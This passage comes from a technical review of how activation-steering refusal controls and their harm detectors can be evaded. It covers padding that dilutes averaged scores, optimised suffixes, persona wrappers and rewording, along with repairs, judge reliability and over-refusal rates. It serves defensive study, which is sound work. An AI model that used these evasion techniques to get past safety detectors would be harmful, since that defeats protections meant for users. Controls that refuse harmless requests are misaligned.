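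Stopping the push from going below zero prevents the reversal, but the model still doesn't refuse either disguised request. With a minimum push of 1.2 it refuses both, but it also refuses the sensitive harmless request. The sensitive request and the first disguised one both have a reading of 1, so any rule that looks only at the reading must push them equally. A minimum between 1 and 1.1 would sort all five requests correctly, but only because these two requests differ by 0.1 in their tendency to refuse. If the disguised request also had a tendency of 0.9, no such rule could refuse it without refusing the sensitive one.

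False triggering requires raising the reading rather than lowering it. If extra text raised the ordinary harmless request's reading from 0.5 to 1.6, the reading would cross the threshold and the push of 2 would make the model refuse. An attacker could plant such text in a document that other people ask the model to summarise.

The example treats the harm reading and the tendency to refuse as separate numbers, and measurements on real models give some support for this. Zhao and colleagues measured the positions of successful jailbreaks along a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction in Llama-3.1-8B. A role-play jailbreak and a jailbreak with an automatically optimised string of text had nearly the same average position on the harmfulness direction (−17.5 and −17.0) but were far apart on the refusal direction (−71.8 and −26.4). Some controls also separate the two by design. *Locating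 and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) uses a probe to decide whether to steer and a different vector to steer.

### Crossing a linear detector

The weak points of real steering rules follow from their formulas. The calculations below show what would happen if a prompt produced a certain activation, but they are not evidence that anyone has found such a prompt.

Take a linear probe with score s = w · x + b, which triggers the control when s exceeds a threshold τ. Moving x by a distance t directly against w lowers the score by t‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. The shortest move that brings the score down to the threshold therefore has length

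t = (s − τ) / ‖w‖

For example, let w = (3, 4), b = 0 and τ = 10. The activation (3, 4) scores 25, which is 15 above the threshold. Since w has length 5, moving the activation a distance of 15/5 = 3 in the direction opposite to w is enough to reach the threshold. The new activation is (1.2, 1.6), which scores exactly 10.

The shortest distance to the boundary is the margin s − τ divided by the length of w, so the margin alone is a poor measure of robustness. Multiplying w, b and τ by ten makes the margin ten times larger but leaves the distance unchanged. A move at 60 degrees to the shortest route has to be twice as long to reach the boundary. For a curved boundary, replacing w with the local gradient gives an estimate of the distance for small moves.

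DSAS multiplies its push by a probe's probability, so the push shrinks gradually as the probability falls, with no threshold. To reduce the push from 90% to 10% of full strength, an attacker must lower the probe's pre-sigmoid score from 2.2 to −2.2, which requires moving the activation by at least 4.4 divided by the length of the probe's weight vector. A sigmoid is always positive, so multiplying by it cannot reverse the underlying steering method's push.

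### Diluting CAST's cosine

Let a be the activation's component along CAST's condition vector, and let b now stand for the length of everything else in the activation. In its basic form, the cosine score is

|a| / √(a² + b²)

An attacker can lower this score without changing a by adding any activity unrelated to the condition, which increases b. When b is much larger than a, doubling b roughly halves the score.

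The effect on steering depends on the model. Of the seven models for which Lee and colleagues report a harm gate, four steer when the score is above the threshold and three when it is below. Suppose a = 3 and b rises from 60 to 100, so the score falls from 0.050 to 0.030. The smaller Qwen 1.5 Chat model steers above 0.031, so this change would switch its steering off. Hermes 2 Pro steers below 0.048, so the same change would switch its steering on. Such padding could therefore stop the Qwen model from steering on a harmful request, or make Hermes steer on a harmless one. To keep Hermes from steering on a harmful request, an attacker would have to raise the score by making |a| larger relative to b.

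Averaging over tokens gives a second way to dilute the score. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so text placed after a request changes the average but not the activations of the request's own tokens. If 20 tokens have an average component of 3 along the condition vector and 60 later tokens have an average of 0, the overall average is 0.75. If b stays about the same, the score drops to roughly a quarter of its original value. Lee and colleagues mention that averaging could introduce length-related biases and suggest that the last token may be more informative for longer prompts.

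IBM's published code for CAST averages the activations by default and projects the average onto the condition vector. It then applies tanh to each coordinate of the projection, which maps the coordinate to a value between −1 and 1, and takes the cosine between the result and the unprojected average.

The tanh step changes small coordinates very little. If a = 3 and the condition vector is spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, each coordinate of the projection is about 0.05, and tanh changes it by less than 0.1%. Tanh squeezes large coordinates towards 1 or −1, which turns the projected vector away from the condition vector. Activity at right angles to the condition vector can then raise or lower the score, and the score can become negative, which is impossible in the basic form. The score also starts to depend on the activation's length. But the tanh step doesn't prevent dilution, because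 activity at right angles to both the condition vector and its squeezed version still makes the activation longer without adding to the match.

CAST checks its condition only while the model processes the prompt, so a gate that stays shut then stays shut for the whole response.

An ordinary CAST rule adds the refusal vector or does nothing, so its effect cannot reverse. But if an operator also uses a rule that subtracts the vector for some permitted category, that rule would suppress the refusal of a harmful request that met its condition. Lee and colleagues found that rules for adding and removing refusals can conflict when combined, though they did not test whether an attacker could exploit this.

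### Cancelling AlphaSteer's push

AlphaSteer scales the refusal vector by a linear score q, which is near 1 on harmful training prompts. Because q is linear, the scores of an activation's components add up. An attacker could therefore leave in place whatever makes a request score 1 and cancel the steering by adding a component that scores −1. A component with a more negative score would reverse the steering. Setting negative scores to zero would prevent the reversal, as in the worked example, but Sheng and colleagues' formula does not do this. They warn that someone could misuse the method by fitting it to the negative of the refusal vector. That requires control over how the matrix is built, while making q negative would require only a suitable prompt.

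A harmful request would also escape steering if its activation stayed within the directions that AlphaSteer reserves for harmless prompts, because the map is zero there. The number of these directions depends on the percentage of eigenvalues that Sheng and colleagues treat as zero. A higher percentage leaves an attacker fewer directions to use, but it also makes the steering respond to directions in which harmless prompts vary more, so it steers harmless prompts more strongly.

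Making the activation longer or shorter does little to weaken or reverse steering. The change that steering makes grows or shrinks in the same proportion, so the steered activation still points in the same direction.

### Looking harmless to AdaSteer

AdaSteer's refusal coefficient is partly protected against manipulation because it shrinks as a prompt's activation moves towards refusal. An attacker who wants to weaken the refusal steering must therefore move the activation in the direction that makes the model more likely to refuse even without steering, which offsets some of the attacker's gain.

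The compliance coefficient has no such protection, because AdaSteer adds more of the compliance vector the more harmless a prompt looks. On Llama-3.1, jailbreaks written in a cipher had an average position of −12.8 on the harmfulness direction and an average compliance coefficient of 0.10. For ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval, the averages were 6.0 and 0.22. A cipher prompt that reached the position of an ordinary instruction would get about twice as much of the compliance vector. Whether the combined steering would then push the model away from refusal depends on the refusal coefficient and the relative lengths of the two vectors.

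### Misleading a learned boundary

To get past BarrierSteer, an attacker needs activations that satisfy all four networks behind Tran and colleagues' learned safety function B, so that B wrongly rates them as safe. The method also checks the tokens the model generates, so B must keep rating the activations as safe while the model writes the harmful answer. An attack that only makes the prompt's activations look safe may therefore fail during generation.

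The strength of the correction can never be negative, but its direction is the gradient of B at the current activation, which changes with the input. If that gradient points in a harmful direction, a positive correction could reverse the intended steering. None of the designs with a fixed refusal vector can fail in quite this way.

ASTRA cannot reverse in the way AlphaSteer can, because it sets negative readings to zero, but dilution can still weaken its push. ASTRA multiplies the length of the activation by a cosine, whose angle it measures from the average activation. Extra unrelated activity lowers this cosine. When the average is much longer than the prompt's deviation from it, the length hardly changes, so the push weakens. If ASTRA measured the angle from the origin, the length would rise by the same factor as the cosine fell, and the push would stay the same.

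### Whether such inputs must exist

Mitra (2026), in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, argues that if a control decides whether to act by comparing the activation at a single layer with a benign reference, it misses any attack that places the activation inside that reference. The reference could be a cone around a direction, as in CAST, or a space such as AlphaSteer's. Checking every generated token doesn't solve the problem, according to Mitra, because the activation may look benign throughout. Repeated checks catch only activations that leave the reference later.

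A rule that depends only on a reading must treat two inputs with the same reading alike. This argument is sound but limited, because it applies to every detector that can make mistakes. The practical risk depends on whether a harmful prompt can produce a benign reading. Mitra's experiments were meant to show that some do, but in November 2026 Mitra reported errors in the evaluation code and said that the experimental results are not supported. The theoretical argument doesn't depend on those results, but it doesn't establish how common such prompts are or how hard they are to find.

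### What limits the attacker

In the calculations above, activations can be changed freely, but an attacker can only choose text. Prompts are finite strings of tokens, so they produce a countable set of activations, with gaps in between. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, under assumptions that hold for typical models, an activation changed by steering almost surely lies in one of these gaps, so no prompt reproduces it exactly.

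They also looked for such prompts in three models of about a billion parameters or fewer. Their algorithm recovers a prompt from its activations by testing every possible token at each position. It recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations, but with steered activations it always failed at the first token. When they instead chose the nearest token at each position, they mostly got the original prompt back, and the model responded to it as if it had not been steered.

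In one test, a Llama-3-8B model with extra training against internal perturbations resisted a simple text-based attack on every harmful request, but editing its activations to steer it away from refusal succeeded on 91% of them. This result is a reason not to treat success in editing activations as evidence that a prompt could do the same.

However, the theorem gives a detector little protection, because it concerns only exact matches. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close a prompt can come, and an attacker who wants to get below a threshold can use any activation on the other side. The attacker also has many prompts to choose from, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ different prompts of 20 tokens each. An attacker may not even need to imitate steering. When Mishra and colleagues put 32 to 64 examples of harmful questions and answers before a request, Llama-3.2-1B often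 stopped refusing, even though its activations moved further away from the steered ones.

The more practical obstacle is that replacing a word shifts thousands of the activation's coordinates at once, rather than moving the activation along the shortest route to the threshold. The same replacement may lower the harm reading, make the model more likely to refuse and make the request less clear.

To get a harmful answer, an attacker needs a prompt whose activation makes the control too weak or reverses it, but which the model can still answer usefully. Random text might produce a very low harm reading, but the answer would be useless.

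The protection given by the second requirement probably depends on what the detector measures. To explain how to do a task, a model has to represent the task, but it does not necessarily have to represent that the task is harmful. If the detector responds mainly to alarming words, an attacker can rephrase them and still get the same answer. A detector that responds to the content the model needs for its answer is harder to evade.

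Zhao and colleagues' cipher attacks partly meet both requirements. Without steering, Llama-3.1-8B resisted none of them, so the encoding did not prevent the model from answering. They also scored lowest on the harmfulness direction among the seven jailbreak families tested, though still higher than ordinary instructions. AdaSteer stopped 82% of them, its lowest rate for any family on that model. However, the score is only loosely related to how often AdaSteer succeeds. Harmful requests translated into other languages scored almost as low as the cipher prompts, and AdaSteer stopped all of them.

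False triggering is easier because the added text only has to push the reading in the wrong direction. The attacker wants a refusal, so the model doesn't also have to give a useful answer.

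## Inputs that stop the detector from triggering

If a detector does not trigger, the steering vector is never added, even if it would have worked. To tell whether an attack defeated the detector or the vector, researchers can run the same prompts against a gated control and against always-on steering with the same vector. If only the gated control fails, the attack defeated the detector. Bosco and Srinivasan made this comparison in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) and also attacked the detector directly.

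### The same steering with and without a detector

Bosco and Srinivasan ran most of their tests on Falcon-Mamba-7B, a state-space model. Such models have no attention and instead carry information forward in a state that they update at every token. They also tested Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which use attention; RWKV-6, a recurrent model of a different design; and Zamba2-7B, a hybrid of attention and state-space layers. All five models have roughly 7 or 8 billion parameters.

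The detector is a linear probe that averages the activations of the prompt's tokens at one layer and turns the result into a probability of harm. If the probability exceeds 0.5, the control adds a refusal vector at several layers for the whole answer. Otherwise, the model runs unmodified. The control runs the probe only once per prompt because the tokens that follow a flagged prompt also score as harmful, so checking every token would keep triggering it. The refusal vector is a difference in means rather than the probe's own direction, because the probe's direction detects harm well but does not control refusal when added.

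The Falcon-Mamba tests used 200 harmful requests for each of three published jailbreaks. Prefix injection asks the model to start its answer compliantly, and the other two put the request into a role-play or a piece of fiction. Over-refusal was measured on XSTest's harmless prompts.

| Control | Prefix injection | Role-play | Fiction | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 81.5% | 87.0% | 12.0% |
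| Always-on steering | 5.0% | 30.0% | 16.5% | 86.0% |
| Gated steering | 5.0% | 30.0% | 16.5% | 12.0% |

The attack success rates in the last two rows are identical because the detector triggered on every harmful prompt, so both controls steered in the same way and the detector made a difference only on harmless prompts. The transformers showed the same pattern. Over-refusal was 10% on Llama and 11% on Mistral when the detector gated steering, compared with 87% and 69% when steering was always on.

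The 12.0% comes from an easy test, since the detector's training data included the same kind of XSTest prompt. On the hard subset of OR-Bench, the detector flagged 21% of harmless prompts, and over-refusal rose from 32.5% to 46.3%. The jailbreaks were also easy to detect because none was designed to avoid the detector.

### Lowering the average

Harmless text added after a request dilutes an averaged score. Bosco and Srinivasan tested this by appending ordinary sentences to harmful prompts for Falcon-Mamba. The detector still triggered with two added sentences, and attack success was 2.5%. It triggered on 81% of prompts with four sentences, 30% with six and 6% with eight. Attack success had reached 90.0% with eight sentences.

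They then searched for a suffix, a short text placed after the request, that would lower the detector's score as far as possible. They optimised it on one set of harmful prompts and tested it on another. The detector triggered on every prompt without the suffix and on none with it. Attack success rose from 6.7% to 95.0%, about the rate with no control. The steering vector and its strength were the same in both cases.

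This search uses the detector's score for each candidate text, so only an attacker with full knowledge can run it. But one suffix also worked on new requests, so such an attacker could find a suffix once and share it with people who can only send prompts.

Every answer in these tests was only 64 tokens long, or roughly 50 words. This hardly matters for the evasion result, because the detector makes its decision before the model writes anything, and the unprotected model's attack success rate under prefix injection was still 98.0% at 256 tokens. However, the low attack success rates under steering rise when the model writes longer answers, so the short answers make the control look more effective than it is when it triggers.

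### The position of the threshold

The detector's threshold, a probability of 0.5, corresponds to a raw probe score of 0. On Falcon-Mamba, harmful prompts had a median score of about 7.8, while harmless ones clustered around −23.7. The threshold was therefore much closer to the harmful prompts, and an attacker had to lower the score by only about 8 points to get past it. The optimised suffix brought the median down to −7.7, which is below the threshold but still far above the score of a typical harmless prompt.

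Bosco and Srinivasan moved the threshold to about −18, so that 1% of harmless prompts would trigger the detector. The averaging detector then caught every prompt with the suffix, and it kept triggering when they appended as many as 256 harmless sentences. They attribute the successful evasion to averaging, but by their own measurements a better threshold would also have stopped it.

There are reasons not to rely on the new threshold alone. The researchers did not repeat the search with a larger budget to see whether a suffix could reach −18, and they acknowledge that text with a strongly negative score might reach it. A lower threshold also flags more harmless prompts. The detector already flagged 21% of the hard OR-Bench prompts at the old threshold, and the researchers don't report the rate at the new one.

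The third reason is that the detector averages at most 128 prompt tokens, according to the paper's list of settings. If that limit also applied in the padding test, most of the 256 sentences never entered the average, so the detector's resistance to them is little evidence of how it handles long prompts. With such a limit, the detector would also miss any request that came after the first 128 tokens.

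### Weighting the most harmful tokens

The other repair changes the pooling rule. Instead of giving each token equal weight, it gives more weight to tokens with higher scores:

s_pool = Σₜ wₜsₜ, where wₜ = exp(τsₜ) / Σⱼ exp(τsⱼ)

Here sₜ is the probe's score for token t, and τ is a constant (not the threshold) that sets how much extra weight the rule gives to high scores. At τ = 0 the rule gives the ordinary average of the scores, and as τ grows the result approaches the maximum score.

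Suppose a request has two tokens that score 6 and 2. Their average is 4, and with τ = 1 the weighted score is 5.93. If an attacker adds six tokens that score −4 each, the average falls to −2, but the weighted score is still 5.93 because each added token has only about 1/22,000 of the weight of the token that scored 6.

In state-space models, as in transformers, a suffix adds new scores but cannot change the scores of the request before it. Very low scores get almost no weight.

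On Falcon-Mamba, the weighted detector triggered on every prompt containing the suffix that had defeated the average, at the same 1% false positive rate. Bosco and Srinivasan then optimised a new suffix against the weighted detector. After 200 rounds of search, the detector still triggered on every prompt, and the median score had risen slightly, from 45.7 to 46.0. The structure of the rule explains why the search failed, which makes this stronger evidence than a failed search usually is, since a better search might otherwise succeed.

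They call the weighted score unaffected by padding "by construction", which is slightly too strong, because only a true maximum can never fall when text is added after the request. In the example above, 400 added tokens that score 3 each would pull the weighted score from 5.93 down to 3.14. Each has a twentieth of the top token's weight, but their combined weight is about 20 times the top token's. The gaps between scores on Falcon-Mamba are large enough that an attacker would need an impractical amount of padding, but a detector with a smaller gap would be less safe.

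*More Is Never Less* (2026) studies the same problem in malware detection, where attackers add harmless features to a malicious program. If the classifier sums the features, the additions cancel the evidence of malice. If it takes the maximum, added features can't lower the score, but each one might raise it. A detector of harmful prompts that takes the maximum therefore gives more false alarms as prompts get longer.

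Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) ran into both problems at a much larger scale in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They trained probes on the activations of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They used only shorter prompts for training, but tested the probes on requests buried in very long prompts full of code.

| Pooling rule | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
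|---|---|---|
| Average of a linear probe | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Average with learned weights | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Maximum of a linear probe's moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Sum of 20 separate maxima | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| Maximum over ten-token windows, with learned weights | 3.03% | 1.23% |

The second row uses the same kind of exponential weighting as the repair for Falcon-Mamba, but a separate learned vector sets the weights. It still missed most attacks, as one would expect if a huge number of small weights outweighed a few large ones. Kramár and colleagues chose the design in the last row for further experiments. It avoids both kinds of error fairly well, so the trade-off between them is not fixed. However, simply replacing an average with a maximum can make a detector unusable on long prompts.

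Padding did less damage in a smaller test. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) appended harmless tokens to jailbreak prompts for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and tested a detector that reads only the last token. The detector's F1 score fell by 1.3 points with 50 added tokens and by 4.8 with 200. Taking the maximum over the layers reduced the loss at 200 tokens to 2.1 points, but lowered F1 by 0.4 points on prompts without padding. The padding was not optimised against the detector. Taking the maximum over layers is also a different fix from taking it over tokens.

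All of these repairs deal with text added around an unchanged request, and the guarantee for Falcon-Mamba covers only text added after the request. Rewording the request or placing words before it can change the activations of every token in it. Bosco and Srinivasan exclude rewording because they say it changes the request, but a person can ask for the same thing in many ways. Kramár and colleagues had a language model rewrite short cyberattack requests as stories, and kept only those that still drew a harmful answer. Their chosen probe missed 42.46% of these, compared with 8.58% of the plain requests. They say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

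The Gemini results suggest that the weakness of averaging is not limited to small models. They provide less evidence about whether the optimised suffix would work on larger models, since Bosco and Srinivasan tested it only on Falcon-Mamba. A larger model may separate harmful from harmless prompts more widely, or a working suffix may be harder to find, but neither paper measures this.

### A suffix optimised against the steering

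An attack can also weaken a detector without targeting it. For each of 100 harmful requests to Mistral-7B, Bosco and Srinivasan optimised a suffix to make the model begin its answer by agreeing. They first did this on the unprotected model, then repeated it with always-on steering, so the new suffixes had to work despite the refusal vector. They call this second attack gate-aware, although the search included the steering but not the detector.

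Two safety classifiers judged the answers: Meta's Llama Guard 3, the main judge in the paper, and Google's ShieldGemma-9B. The table gives attack success for one run of each attack.

| Suffix optimised on | Control during the test | Llama Guard | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected model | None | 41.0% | 16.0% |
| Unprotected model | Gated steering | 18.0% | 5.0% |
| Steered model | None | 42.0% | 16.0% |
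| Steered model | Gated steering | 44.0% | 12.0% |
| Steered model | Always-on steering | Not reported | 5.0% |

The attacks used three random seeds, for 300 requests in all. With the gate, the attack success rate as judged by ShieldGemma was 3.7% for the first kind of suffix and 15.3% for the second. With always-on steering, the rate for the second kind was only 2.3%. Both setups used the same refusal vector, so the difference must come from the detector. Always-on steering is still not a solution, because it refuses too many harmless requests.

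Bosco and Srinivasan found that the second kind of suffix lowered the detector's scores, even though the search had no access to them. As a result, the gate applied the vector at fewer layers. (This implies a separate decision at each layer, but they describe one decision per prompt.) A likely reason the scores fell is that a suffix that counteracts a push towards refusal also moves the activations away from what the detector associates with harm. If so, keeping the detector secret would not fully protect it from an attacker who has the model and the steering vector.

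The same attack failed on Falcon-Mamba. The detector triggered on all 100 prompts, and attack success was 1.0%, compared with 15.0% without the control. They conclude that Falcon-Mamba's detector is more robust than Mistral's. But the suffix they had optimised directly against an averaging detector on Falcon-Mamba stopped that detector from triggering at all. The gate-aware result shows only that a search for agreeable answers did not happen to lower the detector's score on Falcon-Mamba as it did on Mistral.

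### Two judges that disagree

The gate failed on Mistral, but how badly depends on the judge. It lowered attack success slightly, from 16.0% to 12.0%, when ShieldGemma was the judge. With Llama Guard as the judge, the gate didn't help at all, since attack success was 44.0% with it and 42.0% without it.

Bosco and Srinivasan think the Llama Guard figure is an artefact. The suffix makes the model start with words of agreement, and they argue that Llama Guard may classify such an answer as harmful even if the model goes on to refuse. They trust ShieldGemma more here because it evaluates the whole response.

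This explanation is possible, but it doesn't fit their other results well. The first kind of suffix aimed at the same agreeable opening, and there Llama Guard recorded a drop from 41.0% to 18.0%. They also prefer Llama Guard to a keyword check precisely because it reads the full response. And when the detector doesn't trigger, the model isn't steered, so there is no steered refusal to misread. The explanation works best for prompts where the gate applied the vector at only some layers, which might produce an agreeable opening followed by a refusal.

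Their check against human raters also favours Llama Guard, which matched the raters on 94.8% of the 97 answers that two raters agreed on. Its five errors were all safe answers that it counted as harmful. That is the direction they suggest, but five errors are too few to explain a gap of 32 points. ShieldGemma missed ten answers that both raters considered harmful. However, these answers all came from Falcon-Mamba, and the judges may behave differently on Mistral's answers to optimised suffixes.

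Other tests give reasons to doubt both judges. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports an average F1 score of 62.33 out of 100 for ShieldGemma-9B on six benchmarks of harmful responses. In *CourtGuard* (2026), ShieldGemma-9B missed most attacks in two adaptive families, with F1 scores below 0.20 out of 1. The low attack success rates it measured on Mistral may therefore be underestimates.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared the verdicts of four automatic judges, including Llama Guard 3, with 6,642 human labels on answers to jailbreaks, including jailbreaks with optimised suffixes. On average the judges did only slightly better than chance, and sometimes they all gave the same wrong verdict. The sample makes them look worse than they would in ordinary use because it contains only answers that another judge had flagged as harmful, which leaves out most obvious refusals. But the study shows that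 a judge can count many harmless answers as successful attacks.

Llama Guard's verdicts on always-on steering would help to show whether the gate failed. If the figure were also around 40%, the agreeable opening would be a good explanation, because always-on steering doesn't depend on the gate. A low figure would suggest that the gate had stopped working. Bosco and Srinivasan don't report this figure. Human ratings of the Mistral answers would be even better evidence.

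The practical result depends less on the choice of judge. Even with ShieldGemma as the judge, the attack's 15.3% success rate under the gate is close to the 17.7% measured on the unprotected model with the first kind of suffix. By either judge, the gate had lost most of its value. The claim that always-on steering withstood the attack, however, depends entirely on ShieldGemma.

### Wrappers that hide a request

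A published persona wrapper evaded the detector on RWKV-6 without the optimisation that the earlier evasions required. The wrapper is text that instructs the model to play a character without restrictions. The detector triggered on 100% of plain harmful prompts and on none of them inside the wrapper, and the average probability of harm it assigned fell from 1.000 to 0.011. Because the detector did not trigger, the control had no effect, and the model's answers were identical to its answers without the control.

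Bosco and Srinivasan then tried a detector trained on Llama-3.1-8B. To apply it to RWKV-6, they fitted a rotation that aligns the two models' activations on the same prompts. This detector scored 0.994 on the plain prompts and 0.000 on the wrapped ones. They conclude that the wrapper changes how RWKV-6 represents the request, rather than merely exploiting a badly placed boundary in one detector.

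The second detector adds less support than it seems to, because it reads the same RWKV-6 activations as the first. The rotation also reproduced RWKV-6's own refusal direction almost exactly, so the two detectors may have measured nearly the same thing. The result still suggests that a detector borrowed from another model gives little protection if the wrapper has already changed the activations the detector reads.

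Evading the detector did not usually produce a harmful answer. Without any control, attacks using this wrapper succeeded against RWKV-6 only 19.0% of the time. In the other cases, the model either refused or answered badly. A firing rate of zero is therefore a poor measure of danger without the model's own attack success rate.

The finding may also be specific to this wrapper or this detector. In another test on RWKV-6, the detector triggered on all wrapped harmful prompts. Bosco and Srinivasan don't say which wrapper that test used or explain why the two results differ.

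### Wrappers that set the detector off

Wrappers can also make detectors trigger on harmless prompts. When Bosco and Srinivasan put harmless prompts inside a jailbreak template, detectors trained only on plain prompts triggered on 78% of them on Falcon-Mamba and 100% on Llama and Mistral. The detectors had learned to respond to the template, so they would appear to perform very well in any test that wraps only the harmful prompts. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) reports the same two weaknesses in other jailbreak detectors. Adaptive attacks reduced detection to nearly zero, and harmless prompts that looked malicious caused false alarms.

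The fix was to add wrapped prompts, both harmful and harmless, to the training data so that the wrapper no longer distinguished the two classes. On Falcon-Mamba, false triggering on wrapped harmless prompts fell from 78% to zero, and the detector still caught every harmful prompt, wrapped or not. The same training reduced the rate on Llama and Mistral from 100% to zero. Training a detector to ignore the wrappers it has seen does not guarantee that it will ignore new ones.

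On the hybrid model Zamba2, the repair worked for a detector that reads the output of the attention layers, but one that reads the state-space layers still triggered on every wrapped harmless prompt. Steering at those state-space layers did reduce attack success from 31.7% to 5.0%, so a linear detector may fail to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones even at layers where steering works.

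## Steering that loses force or backfires after it is triggered

Even when a detector triggers correctly, the model can still give a harmful answer, because a steering vector does not have the same effect on every prompt. Its effect may be too weak for a particular wording, or it may steer the model in the wrong direction. Increasing the strength does not always help and sometimes makes harmful answers more common. Always-on steering has the same problems because they come from the vector, not the detector.

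### Rewording a question under steering

*Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models* (Le and Le, 2026) tests whether small wording changes weaken steering. It uses yes/no questions about six personas, including conscientiousness, religious belief and a desire for self-improvement. The steering vector should make the model more likely to give the answer that fits the persona, which is "yes" for some questions and "no" for others.

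They compared four steering methods on five models with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters. Three of the methods use a fixed vector: difference in means, the first principal component (PCA), and a probe-based method called ITI. The fourth, ODESteer, is input-conditioned and computes its steering from a learned barrier function, the same kind of function BarrierSteer uses.

Three automatic tools then reworded the questions. One swapped in synonyms, one altered characters, and one replaced words with suggestions from a small language model. Each tool searched for the wording that made the persona's answer least likely under steering, while keeping similarity to the original question above a threshold. The vector and layer stayed the same.

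Le and Le measure steering by the change it makes to the log-odds of the persona's answer:

gain = log[p / (1 − p)] − log[p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

Here p is the probability of that answer with steering and p₀ the probability without it, both for the same wording. The gain gives two rates. The direction rate is the share of questions with a positive gain, where steering pushes in the right direction. The weakening rate is the share of questions where rewording reduces the gain by any amount.

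Suppose steering raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.8 on the original question, but only from 0.5 to 0.6 on the reworded one. The gain in log-odds falls from 1.39 to 0.41, so the vector still steers in the right direction, but more weakly.

The table gives the direction rate on Qwen3-14B before and after rewording:

| Method | Religious belief | Conscientiousness | Self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
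| PCA | 68% → 16% | 49% → 21% | 74% → 10% |
| Difference in means | 53% → 48% | 90% → 41% | 81% → 33% |
| ITI | 50% → 50% | 90% → 44% | 50% → 50% |
| ODESteer | 54% → 39% | 73% → 24% | 55% → 22% |

The PCA vector for self-improvement lost the most, 64 percentage points, and after rewording it pushed in the right direction on only a tenth of the questions. ODESteer, which computes its push from the input, still lost 15 to 49 points on this model.

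Steering lost strength on 45% to 98% of questions across three models and three personas. Le and Le's conclusion that it loses strength on nearly every question fits Llama-3.2-3B better than the larger models. The rate reached 90% in seven of the 36 combinations of model, persona and method, and six of the seven were on Llama. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest model, the rate was 50% to 70%. Random changes to the gain would produce a decrease about half the time, so this is weak evidence that steering lost strength on that model.

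### How much the persona test can show

Le and Le also report an attack success rate, counting an attack as successful if it lowers the probability of the persona's answer to 0.3 or less. Most attacks succeeded, and the final probabilities were around 0.25 or below. But the search stops once the probability falls below 0.3, so values just under that threshold partly result from the stopping rule.

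An attack may succeed by this count even when steering works. If rewording lowered the unsteered probability from 0.5 to 0.1, and steering then raised it to 0.25, the attack would count as a success even though the vector had a good gain of 1.10. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average probability of the conscientious answer was 0.94 without steering and 0.93 or 0.94 with it, so the attacks mostly overturned answers the model would have given without steering. The direction rate is a better test, because it compares the model with and without steering on the same reworded question.

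Some vectors were at chance before any attack. ITI's direction rate was 50% for two of the three personas on Qwen3-14B, and PCA's was 50% for all three on the 30-billion-parameter model. A rate near 50% can still fall, as PCA's did for conscientiousness on Qwen3-14B, from 49% to 21%. This contradicts Le and Le's argument that such a rate has no room to fall and would therefore hide further damage. If "yes" is the persona's answer half the time, a rate of exactly 50% before and after the attack might instead mean that the vector never represented the persona and pushes towards "yes" whatever the question.

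The similarity threshold is another weak point. A synonym can pass an automatic check and still change the meaning of a yes/no question, which would make a different answer reasonable.

These results are good evidence that a vector's effect can depend on wording, but none of the tests involved refusal. A refusal has to hold for a whole response, whereas a persona answer is a single word. The results therefore don't show how easily someone could reword a harmful request to get past a refusal vector.

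### The choice of layer and a partial repair

Le and Le then reworded the questions used to compute the vectors and chose the steering layer again with LayerNavigator. This method scores each layer by how well it separates the activations for the two answers and how consistently individual examples agree with the vector. According to the paper's summary, the best-scoring layer moved by up to 17 positions, but the detailed results include an average shift of 20 for PCA on Qwen3-30B-A3B.

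An attacker who controls only the prompt cannot cause such a shift, because the operator chooses the layer beforehand. But that layer may suit only the original wording. For ODESteer on Qwen3-14B, LayerNavigator's choice was within 3 layers of the best one on the original questions but 12 to 22 layers away on the reworded ones. On the 30-billion-parameter model, its choice was sometimes more than 20 layers off even without rewording.

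Computing vectors from the reworded questions recovered some of the lost effect. PCA and difference in means improved most, mainly on the medium and large models, and usually with little loss on the original questions. ITI improved less, and ODESteer hardly at all. LayerNavigator often missed the layer where the new vectors worked best, so operators relying on it would get only part of the benefit.

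### Inputs on which a vector acts in reverse

An input is anti-steerable if adding the vector makes the intended answer less likely or doesn't change its likelihood. Le and Le take the term from Tan and colleagues (2024), who found such inputs without any attack. Le and Le also cite Braun and colleagues (2025) for later evidence of this. Tan and colleagues also found that steering became unreliable when they changed the system prompt or put extra instructions before the question.

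A steering vector is usually an average over many training examples, so it may not suit each of them. The model's remaining layers then process the steered activation, and the outcome depends on what else that activation contains. Adding the same vector can therefore help on one prompt and do harm on another.

Limiting the steering strength to zero or above prevents the reversal that a negative coefficient causes, but it doesn't help with anti-steerable inputs. On these inputs, the model moves the wrong way even though the control adds the vector with the correct sign.

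With a refusal vector, the equivalent would be a harmful request that the model is more likely to answer when steered. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, by Bosco and Srinivasan, measured average rates instead of individual prompts, but by several of those averages, the model answered harmful requests more often when steered.

### Too much strength

Bosco and Srinivasan varied the strength of the refusal vector on two transformers under prefix injection, the jailbreak that asks for a compliant opening. The detector triggered on every harmful prompt, so the results depend only on the steering. Each rate below comes from 100 harmful prompts:

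| Strength | Llama-3.1-8B: attack success | Llama: coherent replies | Mistral-7B: attack success | Mistral: coherent replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | – | 97% | – |
| 0.5 | 7% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| 1 | 2% | 100% | 88% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 1% | 100% | 39% | 100% |
| 2 | 1% | 100% | 15% | 100% |
| 3 | 3% | 80% | 78% | 89% |
| 4 | 0% | 63% | 87% | 40% |

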